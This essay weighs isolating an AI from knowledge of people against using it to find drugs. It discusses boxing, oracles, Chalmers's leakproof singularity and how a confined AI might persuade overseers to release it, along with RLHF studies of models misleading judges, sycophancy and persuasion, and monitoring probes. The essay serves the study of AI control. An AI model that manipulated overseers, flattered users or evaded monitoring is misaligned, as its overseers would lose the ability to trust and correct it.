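# The tension between isolating an AI from humans and using it for medical research

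## What isolating an AI means, and why isolation cannot be total

Isolating an artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting what passes between it and people, in either direction. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. The worry is that someone may build a system more capable than its makers before anyone knows how to make its aims agree with human ones. If the makers cannot be sure of the system's aims, they can at least keep it where it cannot act on the world. Stricter versions of isolation also withhold information about people from the system, so that it has little to use if it tries to deceive or manipulate them.

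Medicine is one of the most common reasons people want such systems. A system that designs drugs needs to know how human bodies work, and someone has to tell it which illness to treat and what would count as relief. Its designs are of little use until patients have taken the drugs and doctors have recorded the results. Strict isolation blocks all of this, so the stricter the isolation, the less medicine the system can do. How much less depends a good deal on which information the barrier stops.

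### Boxes, virtual worlds and oracles

A boxed AI runs in a closed computing environment with few or no ways to affect the outside world. The simplest example is a computer with one screen and no network connection, in a locked room. *Boxed AI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, focuses on how builders try to close every route to the outside that the system could exploit, and on their worry about the routes they had to leave open, above all the human operators.

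A virtual world is a simulated environment that designers use instead of the real world to train or observe an AI. It has its own objects and physics, and the AI can act freely there without moving anything outside the computer. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Its designers usually imagine it in a box with a single output, and some have also proposed limiting how it chooses an answer and how much information each answer can contain.

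Boxes and oracles limit what an AI can do, but not necessarily what it knows. A chatbot trained on a large part of the internet can no longer send an email once it is copied onto the computer in the locked room, but it still has everything it learned about flattery, grief and salesmanship. A factory robot, by contrast, has a strong arm but no information about who is standing next to it.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "human models" for what AI systems learn about human preferences and other aspects of human thought and behaviour. Such a model lets a system predict how people think, judge or behave, and Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a good one makes manipulation easier. They add that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop a human model than one that learns from human text and video. A virtual world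 can therefore limit both what an AI can do and what it knows about people, provided its builders don't fill it with realistic people.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument that starts by limiting what an AI can do and ends by limiting what it can know. He presented it at a conference in New York in 2009, and *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) reported the proposal as four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, swallowing the red pill takes a person out of the simulation. Chalmers published the full version as *The singularity* (2010) in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. By "singularity" he means a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, as each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. A leakproof singularity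 would happen entirely inside a virtual world from which nothing gets out.

He begins with the point that designers who have tried to give a system good values will still want to check that they succeeded before they release it. A system with a physical body may compete with people for space and energy, and can hurt them. A system in a virtual world can't do either directly, and its makers can watch how it behaves in many different settings. They can also write the laws of that world so that nothing the system does there lets it escape.

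An AI that nobody observes is of no use to anyone, and its makers cannot learn whether it is benign. But when they observe it, information passes from the simulated world into ours and affects what they do next. Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". Darren Reynolds, a reader who commented on Wood's report, took the same point from the talk and asked why anyone would run a simulation if no information ever comes out of it.

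Chalmers argues that a leak of information can lead to escape because people control the system's confinement. The makers will presumably keep some means of connecting the system to the internet or giving it a body, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on that. The system could then escape by persuading someone to use those means. If it knows people exist and can talk to them, it can offer them many things in return, and curing disease is first on Chalmers's list. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the system for medicine, because an honest offer of a cure and a manipulative one could look exactly alike.

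Chalmers thinks a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as humans are beyond mice would easily get people to release it. It would work out from human psychology which messages lead to release. Even without a conversation, if it had human writing to study, it could model its observers and then behave, while they watched, in whatever way would get them to let it out.

Chalmers set out to stop things leaking out of the virtual world, but Wood quotes him as saying in the talk that "the key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". The makers should not communicate with the system or give it information about themselves. In Wood's summary, the system must also be unable to see how people react to what it does.

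Even then the isolation isn't complete. People design the virtual world, and a clever enough AI inside it could learn something about them from the world's quirks. It might also try strategies that would work if designers existed, even with no evidence that they do. Another commenter on Wood's page pointed out that a simulation rich enough to grow an AI will need constant data and adjustments from outside, and that ordinary software has often detected that it was running on a simulated machine.

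A useful system must let some information out, almost by definition. The claim that a superintelligence that wants to escape "almost certainly will" is a forecast about a kind of mind nobody has encountered. To support it, Chalmers refers to role-playing exercises by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Such exercises can show that a human guard is persuadable, but they don't involve an actual AI. Chalmers also doesn't explain how the danger grows as more information gets out. "Some information" could mean anything from a single yes or no to years of conversation, and medicine needs something between the two.

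Chalmers wrote before large language models, which have made his standard for keeping information from an AI harder to meet. These models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of human text, so they have received the information he wanted to withhold before anyone decides where to run them.

Chalmers thinks that confining a vastly superhuman machine may be hopeless, but that the prospects are better for early systems at or somewhat above the human level. Avoiding red pills and communication should give people at least an initial period to study these systems without handing them control of anything. He considers that almost certainly safer than starting with machines in physical bodies. If a system turns out badly, its makers can leave it in the simulation. He hesitates over switching the simulation off, because destroying conscious inhabitants would be a form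 of genocide, but he sees nothing to stop the makers from slowing it down. If the system turns out well, they can lower the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication.

Chalmers held to that position in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators. One of them, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, had traced the problem back to 1973, when Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" in computer security, and had argued that nobody should ever release the AI, even with good reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because somebody will probably produce an unconfined system sooner or later, and he would rather the first one were benign. He also discusses degrees of leakage. He imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulations and collect only the statistics at the end, and suggests that they might face little danger from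 simulations they don't observe, with the greatest risk coming from the ones they do. A drug search could be somewhat similar, with a long computation that nobody watches and a single result that people read when it stops.

Simulating something like a whole physical world would take enormous computing power, so Chalmers proposes as an alternative a virtual world with relatively simple physics, with the AI's cognitive processes running separately. This would be adequate for observing how a system behaves. But a world with simple physics contains no proteins or lungs, so a system with information only about that world would have none about disease.

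### Safe but useless

Some early readers of Chalmers complained that isolation would make AI less useful. One objected that people want machine intelligence to help them reach their goals, which machines shut away in virtual worlds cannot do. This reader expected developers to test the machines in enclosures, as they do with other software, but not to keep them there permanently. Martin Budden, commenting on Wood's report, added that an intelligence that evolved without human contact might be so alien that dealing with it would be nearly impossible.

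Chalmers can answer part of this. On his plan, isolation is mostly a period of testing, and the useful work comes afterwards. But by then much of the isolation has gone, and people are relying on what they learned while it lasted.

Arbital's *Safe but useless* illustrates the underlying pattern with safety scissors. Blades sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage, and wrapping them in foam rubber makes them harmless but unable to cut paper. The AI equivalent of the wrapped scissors is an oracle that may report only whether a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. People could very likely trust a positive report, since a separate program would check the proof and a single yes or no leaves almost no room for manipulation. But nobody knows how to save the world with certified theorems. Arbital therefore treats the choice of channel as the central difficulty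 of boxing, because the channel must be useless for manipulating the operators and still carry information that matters.

Saving the world is a high bar, however, and a hospital would be content with much less. Arbital uses "game-changing" to mean output that changes the course of history. One good drug for one fatal disease would not qualify, so a restriction that fails Arbital's test could still be worth having in medicine.

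### Bodies, minds and needs

Information about people comes in three kinds, though so far they have been discussed as one thing to let in or keep out. Knowledge of bodies is biology, which includes how cells divide, what a protein binds to, and how the liver breaks down a drug. Knowledge of minds is psychology, which includes what people notice, what they believe, and what persuades them. Knowledge of needs is about what people want, such as whether a patient would accept daily nausea in exchange for a few more months of life.

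In Chalmers's account, an isolated AI escapes by predicting what will persuade an observer to let it out. Knowing the structure of a lung protein gives it no obvious help with that. If designers could give the AI information about biology but not about human psychology, it might still be able to do much of medical research under strict isolation.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a design that depends on such a division. (A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command.) The designers prevent the AI from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows, but it remains extremely good with material objects and technology. Arbital holds that such a system could still achieve some very important things, but calls the restriction very severe. One version of the design needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, which includes modelling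 anything that humans have partly affected. That covers a great deal in medicine, including hospital records, which contain what a doctor decided to measure and what a patient chose to mention.

A commenter below the entry doubted that the idea was worth much thought yet, for two reasons. The commenter would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety, and argued that a system that behaves well until it starts thinking about people has a deep fault that will probably cause trouble in some other way. The first objection seems weaker for drug design than for AI in general, since a chemist's tool gains little from understanding social relationships. The second is stronger, but isolation is meant for cases where designers are unsure whether they have removed such faults, so the objection applies mostly to relying only on the AI's ignorance of people.

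What a patient wants is a fact about the patient's mind, and a system that can predict it already has a small human model. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to make good use of a system without human models, because information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences. But people can work out what patients need and give the system only a biological target, such as a protein to block. Whether medical research can work under strong isolation depends largely on how often this succeeds. Withholding knowledge of minds does medicine little harm if experts can state needs in biological terms and data on bodies reveal little psychology. If knowledge of bodies, minds and needs cannot be separated, any useful data about patients will also teach the system how people think.

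### Four crossings in the search for a lung drug

Suppose a research group wants a boxed AI to find a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and breathing becomes steadily harder. The AI has no network connection, and at the start it knows nothing about people. Four things must cross the barrier before any patient benefits: a statement of need, facts about human bodies, the AI's answer, and the results of trials. All but the answer go in, which is the direction Chalmers ended up most anxious to close.

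The group must first specify what it needs, because "cure this disease" means nothing to a system that has never encountered a patient. It might ask for a molecule that slows the scarring, one that preserves the volume of air a patient can breathe out, or one that lets patients climb their own stairs. These are different tasks, and in picking one the group judges what makes a sick person's life better. The request also reveals something about people, since even an abstract puzzle, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, carries some information about whoever set it. A request for a once-a-day pill, for example, hints that people sleep, keep routines and forget things.

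Most of the data passed to the AI is about bodies, such as gene activity in scarred tissue, the shapes of proteins, lung scans, and the doses at which similar compounds poison the liver. Most of this looks harmless on Chalmers's account. Some of the data is less clearly harmless, because records of breathlessness and cough depend on what patients say, and a list of people who gave up an earlier treatment is partly a record of decisions.

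An isolated AI's answer may be short, perhaps a chemical formula and a dose, which leaves little room for persuasion. But isolation only stops the AI from acting directly. Researchers still read its output, make the compound and give it to people, so the AI affects human bodies through them. Before taking that risk, they will want to know why the compound should work. An explanation gives the AI much more room to persuade them than a formula does, because it contains more information and is meant to convince the reader.

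The group then has to give the system the trial results, since most candidate drugs fail and the system cannot improve on a failure without information about it. These results are human reactions to the system's output, which the leakproof scheme, as Wood summarizes it, would keep from the system entirely. Lung measurements show mainly what the compound did to the scarring, while a note that patients stopped taking the pills, or that a regulator found the evidence unconvincing, shows how people decide. If the group scores the next candidate on approval as well as on lung function, the system has an incentive to learn how people decide as well as what the drug does.

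## Why keep knowledge of people from an AI

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) bases its case against human models on the point that a system scored on people's approval has an incentive to learn how people decide. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though much of its reasoning also applies to weaker systems. It distinguishes what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to check whether they are getting it, such as giving a rating or skimming a report. A human model captures the procedures. What passes the check is usually what people want, but a system that searches hard for whatever passes will tend to find the cases where it isn't. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

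### Looking good and being good

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a city that wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. The engineers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe. They run it on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and metrics. Now they have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

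If the AI has no model of its readers, the fact that a plan looks good is decent evidence that it is good. Such a model weakens that evidence, because the AI may find it easier to produce a bad plan that looks good than a good one. The engineers have only their own judgement to rely on, so when the best-looking plan isn't the best one, they will still choose it.

They lack an independent audit, a check by a judge whose habits the system has not learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to an exam. The mark is a fairly good measure of what a student knows if the student has learned the material, but if the student has practised on past papers instead, it measures skill at passing exams, and the higher it climbs, the less it reflects knowledge of the subject.

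Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this could matter. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of a system's designs are good, and that 90% of the good ones look good to the judges. Suppose also that 5% of the bad ones look good. Then

P(good, given that it looks good) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 designs are good, and the judges pass 90 of these along with 45 bad ones. A design that passes is then good 67% of the time. If the system has learned what the judges look for, and 60% of its bad designs look good to them, the same 90 good designs pass along with 540 bad ones, and the figure drops to 14%. The judges are as careful as before, but their approval is now only weak evidence that a design is good, since 10% of all the designs are good.

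The calculation assumes that knowledge of people doesn't change the share of good designs. This may understate the value of a human model, since a system that understands passengers should design better buses. If 60% of bad designs still got through, about 57% of all the system's designs would have to be good before the judges could trust a good-looking one as much as in the first case. That would be a large improvement on 10%, but not an absurd one. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that giving up human models makes a system less useful.

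Keeping knowledge of people from an AI doesn't completely solve the problem. When engineers reject a strange design, adjust the system and try again, they select for versions whose mistakes they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can tailor its designs to the judges throughout its search.

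*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict human ratings, then train a second model to score well with the first. Wen and colleagues used RLHF on two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the programs, they replaced the rating model with a simple reward that imitated how their judges checked programs, by running a couple of easy tests. Human judges then had three minutes to assess each answer or ten minutes to assess each program.

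After the model was trained, the judges approved more of its output, although it was barely more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted on the questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward designed for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass every test the judges wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the models misled the judges far less often, as expected from the audit argument. Using the programming figures in the illustrative calculation above would lower the chance that a good-looking design is good from 25% to 17%.

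These results are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial but think the bugs are serious enough to threaten the conclusions. The arithmetic of the audit doesn't depend on this dispute, but nobody can say with confidence how far ordinary training moves a system from the first case towards the second.

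Medicine has one advantage over the city because a laboratory test or a scan can check the AI's claims fairly independently. Scar tissue in a lung responds to a compound in the same way whatever the AI wrote about it. But researchers can test only a few candidates, and they choose them by reading what the AI wrote.

### Errors that draw on what people value

Kumar and Garrabrant next argue that even a team with a correct theory of safe AI may write faulty code, so they want every system that resembles the intended design to be safe too. A bug changes how a system uses its knowledge, and if that includes knowledge of what people value, some bugs will make it act on those values in the wrong way. Their toy example is a plus sign that should be a minus, which reverses the system's objective. A puzzle-solving system with this bug would fail at puzzles, but a system that pursues human preferences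 would work towards what people like least.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a second term in the objective, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem when it had finished. The model had learned from the ratings what the raters found worst, and a model without that information could not have gone wrong in this way.

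More recent work suggests that a fault can make a model harmful without directly involving human values. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code. The models went on to give malicious advice and to assert that humans should be enslaved. Presumably they drew this material from what they had already learned about people, since insecure code contains none of it. But narrow faults don't always spread. The same article describes models that learned to cheat for reward in training and did not become broadly harmful.

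Outsiders could also extort a system that represents human values accurately and cares about them by threatening those values. A system trying to hide its activities could use a good psychological model to predict what its overseers are likely to miss and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant think that designs for modelling people are similar to designs for manipulating them, so a small error could turn one into the other.

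They give less weight to two further risks, both of which depend on a detailed model of a person becoming like a person itself. The model might be able to suffer, and mistreating it would then be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". It might also act as an agent inside the larger system, with its own aims, though they think human models make this only slightly more likely.

They conclude that designers should model people very well or not at all. Designers should make this choice early, because it affects everything they build afterwards.

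### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie barely models minds, and may represent them only through models its designers have approved. According to Arbital, this restriction should stop the system from manipulating its programmers, creating simulated people who might suffer, or reasoning about distant alien civilisations or superintelligences. It may also make self-improvement harder, because the system would have to model its own mind.

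There are broadly two ways to build such an AI. The first is to let it rewrite itself but give it an internal detector that identifies when a problem is becoming one about minds and sends it to the approved models. The detector would have to screen every hypothesis the system considers and every subprogram it writes, without leaving loopholes or blocking so much harmless computation that the system can't work. The system would also have to keep the detector when it modified itself.

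The second is an AI that doesn't improve itself and runs on algorithms its builders know. Human monitors approve each subject it may think about, and they never approve the subject of how to influence programmers. This design is easier to picture, but it relies on people staying alert. If the system tried to open a new line of thought about humans every second, the monitors could not check them all by hand.

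Arbital allows one exception. The AI may have a somewhat better model of what its programmers intend, as long as the model is not good enough to let it manipulate them. Nobody has shown how good the model can be before manipulation becomes possible. Even with the restriction, most of the other work of making an AI carry out limited tasks and accept correction would remain. Arbital claims only that the restriction might make that work significantly easier.

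### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Garrabrant returned to the subject in 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. In 2019 he and Kumar had written mostly about what a system might do with knowledge of people, but his main concern was now what an overseer could detect. He thought twenty years of work might produce tools for detecting whether a system was reasoning about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of detecting whether it was using its knowledge of humans honestly or to manipulate them. If designers forbid all reasoning about humans, overseers only have to detect whether it is happening.

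Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that has to think about people. But he initially thought that how much a system models people depends largely on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. Sales and marketing require a lot of human modelling, while physics requires little. Garrabrant objected that oversight also gives a system information about people. A system scored only on its results, such as whether a prediction was correct, learns almost nothing about who assigned the score. If people also comment on the steps of its reasoning, it learns what they find convincing and how they think.

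Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He guessed that comments on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a number he admitted he had made up, but add perhaps 1% to what a marketing system already has.

He still wanted the comments. Without them, developers would have to use something like an evolutionary search to let a system find its own way of reasoning, and it might reach correct answers by a process nobody understood. Developers therefore have to choose between leaving a system's reasoning uncorrected and letting it learn about the people who correct it. Garrabrant was unsure which was more dangerous and wanted people to work on both, partly because so few were working on systems without human correction. Shah thought that oversight would probably be good enough to prevent manipulation, and that the approach with human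 feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Shah also argued that an AI's ignorance of people would probably not last as the AI became more capable. A system somewhat above human level that has never thought about people is unlikely to deceive them successfully. But a far more capable system with its own goals might want resources, study the world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this ignorance forever.

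The disagreement is about how well overseers can see inside a system, and one result from Wen and colleagues supports Garrabrant's position. They tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on models that had learned to please human judges. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's objections to the training apply here too, and one failed probe doesn't show that every probe will fail.

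### How current systems persuade

Chalmers's only evidence that an AI could talk its way out of confinement came from role-playing exercises. Experiments with real systems now exist, although none tests escape. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

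The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

AI systems can already out-argue people who argue for a living, at least in writing and among strangers, but it is less clear that they do so by understanding the person they are talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters extra coaching and limited one group of AI systems to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human typing pace. The limited systems had no lead over the coached debaters. Systems without those limits answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable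 claims per conversation, against about 12 for the limited ones. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of personal information directly, in an earlier and much larger experiment where 19 models argued with 76,977 people. Some models received a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some training methods added nine facts such as age and party. This information raised persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and by no more than one point under any method. Instructions to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a simple request to be persuasive. Two techniques that draw more on psychology did worse than the simple request: moral reframing,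 which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation.

This counts against a simple version of the manipulation argument, in which a machine persuades people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. But every model in both studies was trained on human writing, so it already had rough information about what people find convincing. The experiments compare a system that has personal details about its listener with one that doesn't. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about more general knowledge of people, which can't be removed from a language model by withholding a participant's age.

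The results suggest that hiding patients' personal details from a medical AI would do little to make it less persuasive. A system trained mainly on biology could still overwhelm a reader with claims about lung cells, many of them unchecked, if it could write. The experiments better support limiting how much it may write, although they studied opinions on policy among readers who were not experts in the subject.

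The AI's influence on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections but less reassuring about isolating an AI, because an operator who releases a system during the conversation can't undo the release when the effect wears off.

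### Flattery

The audit argument also depends on the premise that the judges' approval rewards something other than quality. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much, gives good evidence for this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge personal disputes. The members had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models told the writer otherwise 51% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

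Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering system or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering system rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Users are poor judges of such advice because they enjoy it, and if developers train on ratings like these, they reward the system for flattery. This can happen even if nobody intended to build a manipulative system.

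There is some direct evidence that flattery depends on what a model assumes about its user. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues (2026) used probes to find these assumptions inside a model, and that altering them changed how much the model flattered users. The assumptions were therefore at least part of the cause. *Social Priors* repeated the correlational part of that study on 300 requests for advice and found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.31 in its original model compared with 0.62 in the earlier study. The link also held in three of four altered versions of the model. In the fourth, flattery correlated with the model's belief that the user was right.

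This finding comes closest to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, because a model's representation of a person affects how closely its answers match what that person wants to hear. It also gives some support to Shah, because the researchers found that representation inside the model and adjusted it without having to keep knowledge of people from the model.

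## Telling an isolated system what people need

Designers who withhold knowledge of people from a medical AI still have to give it a specification, a statement of its task precise enough to judge the system by. "Improve medicine" is too vague, and biology alone can't make it precise. For example, bones thin with age in nearly everyone. A system with perfect data on bone could predict the thinning year by year, but it couldn't determine from those data whether the thinning is an illness or a normal part of growing old. People have to decide that, based partly on what old people want to be able to do.

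Someone also has to decide how to weigh a treatment's side effects against its benefits. Suppose one drug gives people with a certain cancer 12 more months of life with constant nausea, and another gives them 8 months without it. If a month with nausea is worth a fraction w of a month without, the first drug is better when 12w is greater than 8, or when w is above about 0.67. Researchers can measure survival in a trial, but they can get w only from patients, and two patients with the same tumour may give different answers. Designers who leave w out of the specification and score the system on months of life alone have in effect set w at 1.

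Doctors face such choices with dofetilide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of heart drugs, describes a trial of it in patients with severe heart failure. The drug reduced hospital admissions for worsening heart failure but made no difference to the death rate, and 3.3% of those who took it developed a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes. A system could have all these results and still have no basis for recommending or rejecting the drug.

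### Counting the bits in a request

Rohin Shah turned this problem into a general argument in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI could pursue an enormous number of goals, and its designers have to supply enough information to pick out the one they want. Shah measures that information in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities, so n bits divide it by 2^n.

Suppose a system can produce 1,048,576 treatment plans for a disease, and that before anyone instructs it, each is equally likely to be the one patients want. That number is 2^20, so it takes 20 bits to single out one plan. A specification that supplies 8 bits leaves

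2^20 / 2^8 = 2^12 = 4,096

plans that all satisfy it. The system has no reason to prefer the best of these to the worst, and if it picks at random, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the right one.

Shah concludes that the most useful systems will be the ones that get the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, which brings back the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. If designers withhold this information, he expects the system to be much less useful and limited in how well it can do in some fields. He compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant as it was then, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

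Correct interpretation matters because a system can read too much into an instruction. Shah gives the example of a rule that an AI should prefer actions with little impact, other things being equal. The rule supplies only a few bits of information, and he worries that a system that treats it as a complete statement of its goal will never do anything. "Do no harm" could have the same effect in medicine, since a system could most reliably avoid harming anyone with a drug by never prescribing one.

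Isolation looks more practical if many plans are acceptable, because the system then needs less information to find one. If patients would be content with any of 1,024 plans, for example, 10 bits are enough. A specification with 8 correct bits leaves the same 4,096 plans as before, but a quarter of them are now acceptable, and two more bits would rule out the unacceptable ones.

Much of the information medicine needs isn't about what people want. A request to kill a certain bacterium without killing the patient takes one line. Finding a molecule that does it takes far more information, nearly all of it about chemistry and cells. In planning someone's last year of life, by contrast, the drugs are mostly familiar and the hard part is finding out what that person wants. Shah's argument is much stronger for this kind of planning than for finding the molecule.

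A system can also have the bits without understanding the people who supplied them. Twenty yes-or-no answers on a form provide up to 20 bits, and a system can follow them without knowing why the patient gave them. Kumar and Garrabrant are mostly worried about systems that can predict how people judge, and one completed form does little to help a system do that. Shah's conclusion is strongest when nobody can write the bits down and the system must learn to predict them from what people say and do. How far it applies to medicine therefore depends on how much of a medical need people can put in writing.

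### What people leave out of their instructions

Kumar and Garrabrant admit in *Thoughts on Human Models* that it is hard to turn useful tasks into precise ones that don't depend on knowledge of people. They would allow only humans, or systems without human models, to do this, which rules out asking a chatbot to write the specification. They also doubt that success at such tasks is enough, because even if a system could prove any theorem or manufacture things atom by atom, it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to produce a better future.

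Even a precise task leaks some information about the people who wrote it, as the request for a once-a-day pill did. Shah and other researchers have worked on ways to infer human preferences from the state in which people leave their surroundings, so such leaks can contain usable information. Nobody seems to have measured how much a system could learn about people from a hundred requests for drugs, though it is surely far less than a chatbot learns from the internet.

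Explicit objectives are also fragile, because they usually omit things people care about. This is one reason researchers have moved towards indirect instructions, which leave the machine to work out what its designers meant. But Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do that without a model of humans. Designers of an isolated system therefore have to go back to writing out everything they want, despite the likely omissions.

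Even with a perfect specification, an isolated system might be much less useful than the unrestricted systems people could build instead. Some tasks may be easiest for a system that copies parts of human thinking. Shah thinks that developers could probably build AI without human models, but that somebody would build the more useful kind first unless the whole world coordinated or one developer was far ahead. This is a serious objection to isolating all AI, but it matters less to a laboratory that wants one drug and can choose its own system.

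### Safety rules need preferences too

Stuart Armstrong, who has tried to devise many restrictions for AI systems, argues that designers need information about what people value even if they specify only what the system must not do.

He imagines scientists who announce a "low-impact" AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the scientists can't remember which. Everyone would call the yellow light low-impact and the war high-impact. Yet one could easily write a scoring rule that ranks a lit yellow bulb as the worst possible outcome, which would make the war the cautious choice. The rule is absurd, but the abstract definition of "low impact" doesn't exclude it.

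Real restrictions have the same gap. Every action changes something irreversibly, even if only the air currents in a room, so a rule against side effects has to distinguish the changes that matter. Researchers who test such rules often penalise an AI for breaking vases and ignore what it does to the air. Armstrong says that this choice already contains some human values, and that rules meant to make an AI accept correction or only answer questions do too.

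The values a restriction needs are what he calls partial preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* defines these as preferences that exist within a person's mental model of a situation, such as disliking being punched or thinking one painting better than another. A researcher can elicit them by describing a brief hypothetical case and noting the person's reaction. Some cases produce a more complicated reaction, such as one in which ten firefighters could enter a burning cathedral to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die.

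The rule "no serious side effects" depends on the medical designer's judgement about what patients can live with, but doesn't state it. Every drug changes many things in the body. Some drugs turn urine orange, which is harmless, and others slightly weaken the heart, which may not be.

Armstrong accepts that this is easier than giving an AI a full account of human values, because people who disagree about morality still agree about vases. A commenter on his argument went further, thinking that designers could reason informally about which preferences are reasonable and still be justifiably confident, though not certain, of a good outcome. That seems plausible for the worst harms in medicine. Almost everyone would accept a list that included death, blindness and liver failure, and the system would learn little from it about how people think. It is harder to say how often a drug may cause one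 of these harms in return for a given benefit, as dofetilide's 3.3% illustrates.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists and drug companies adopted a purely biological, easily measured objective that turned out to be the wrong one. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. Survivors with these extra beats had a higher risk of sudden death, so it was reasonable to hope that drugs to suppress them would save lives. The number of extra beats served as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates save time and money. A portable monitor can count extra beats in a day, while comparing deaths takes many patients and many months.

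A pilot study compared four drugs with a placebo in 502 patients. The researchers counted a treatment as effective if it reduced extra heartbeats by more than 70% and runs of extra beats by more than 90%. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010), flecainide met this standard in 83% of patients. Encainide came second, ahead of moricizine (66%), imipramine (52%) and the placebo (37%).

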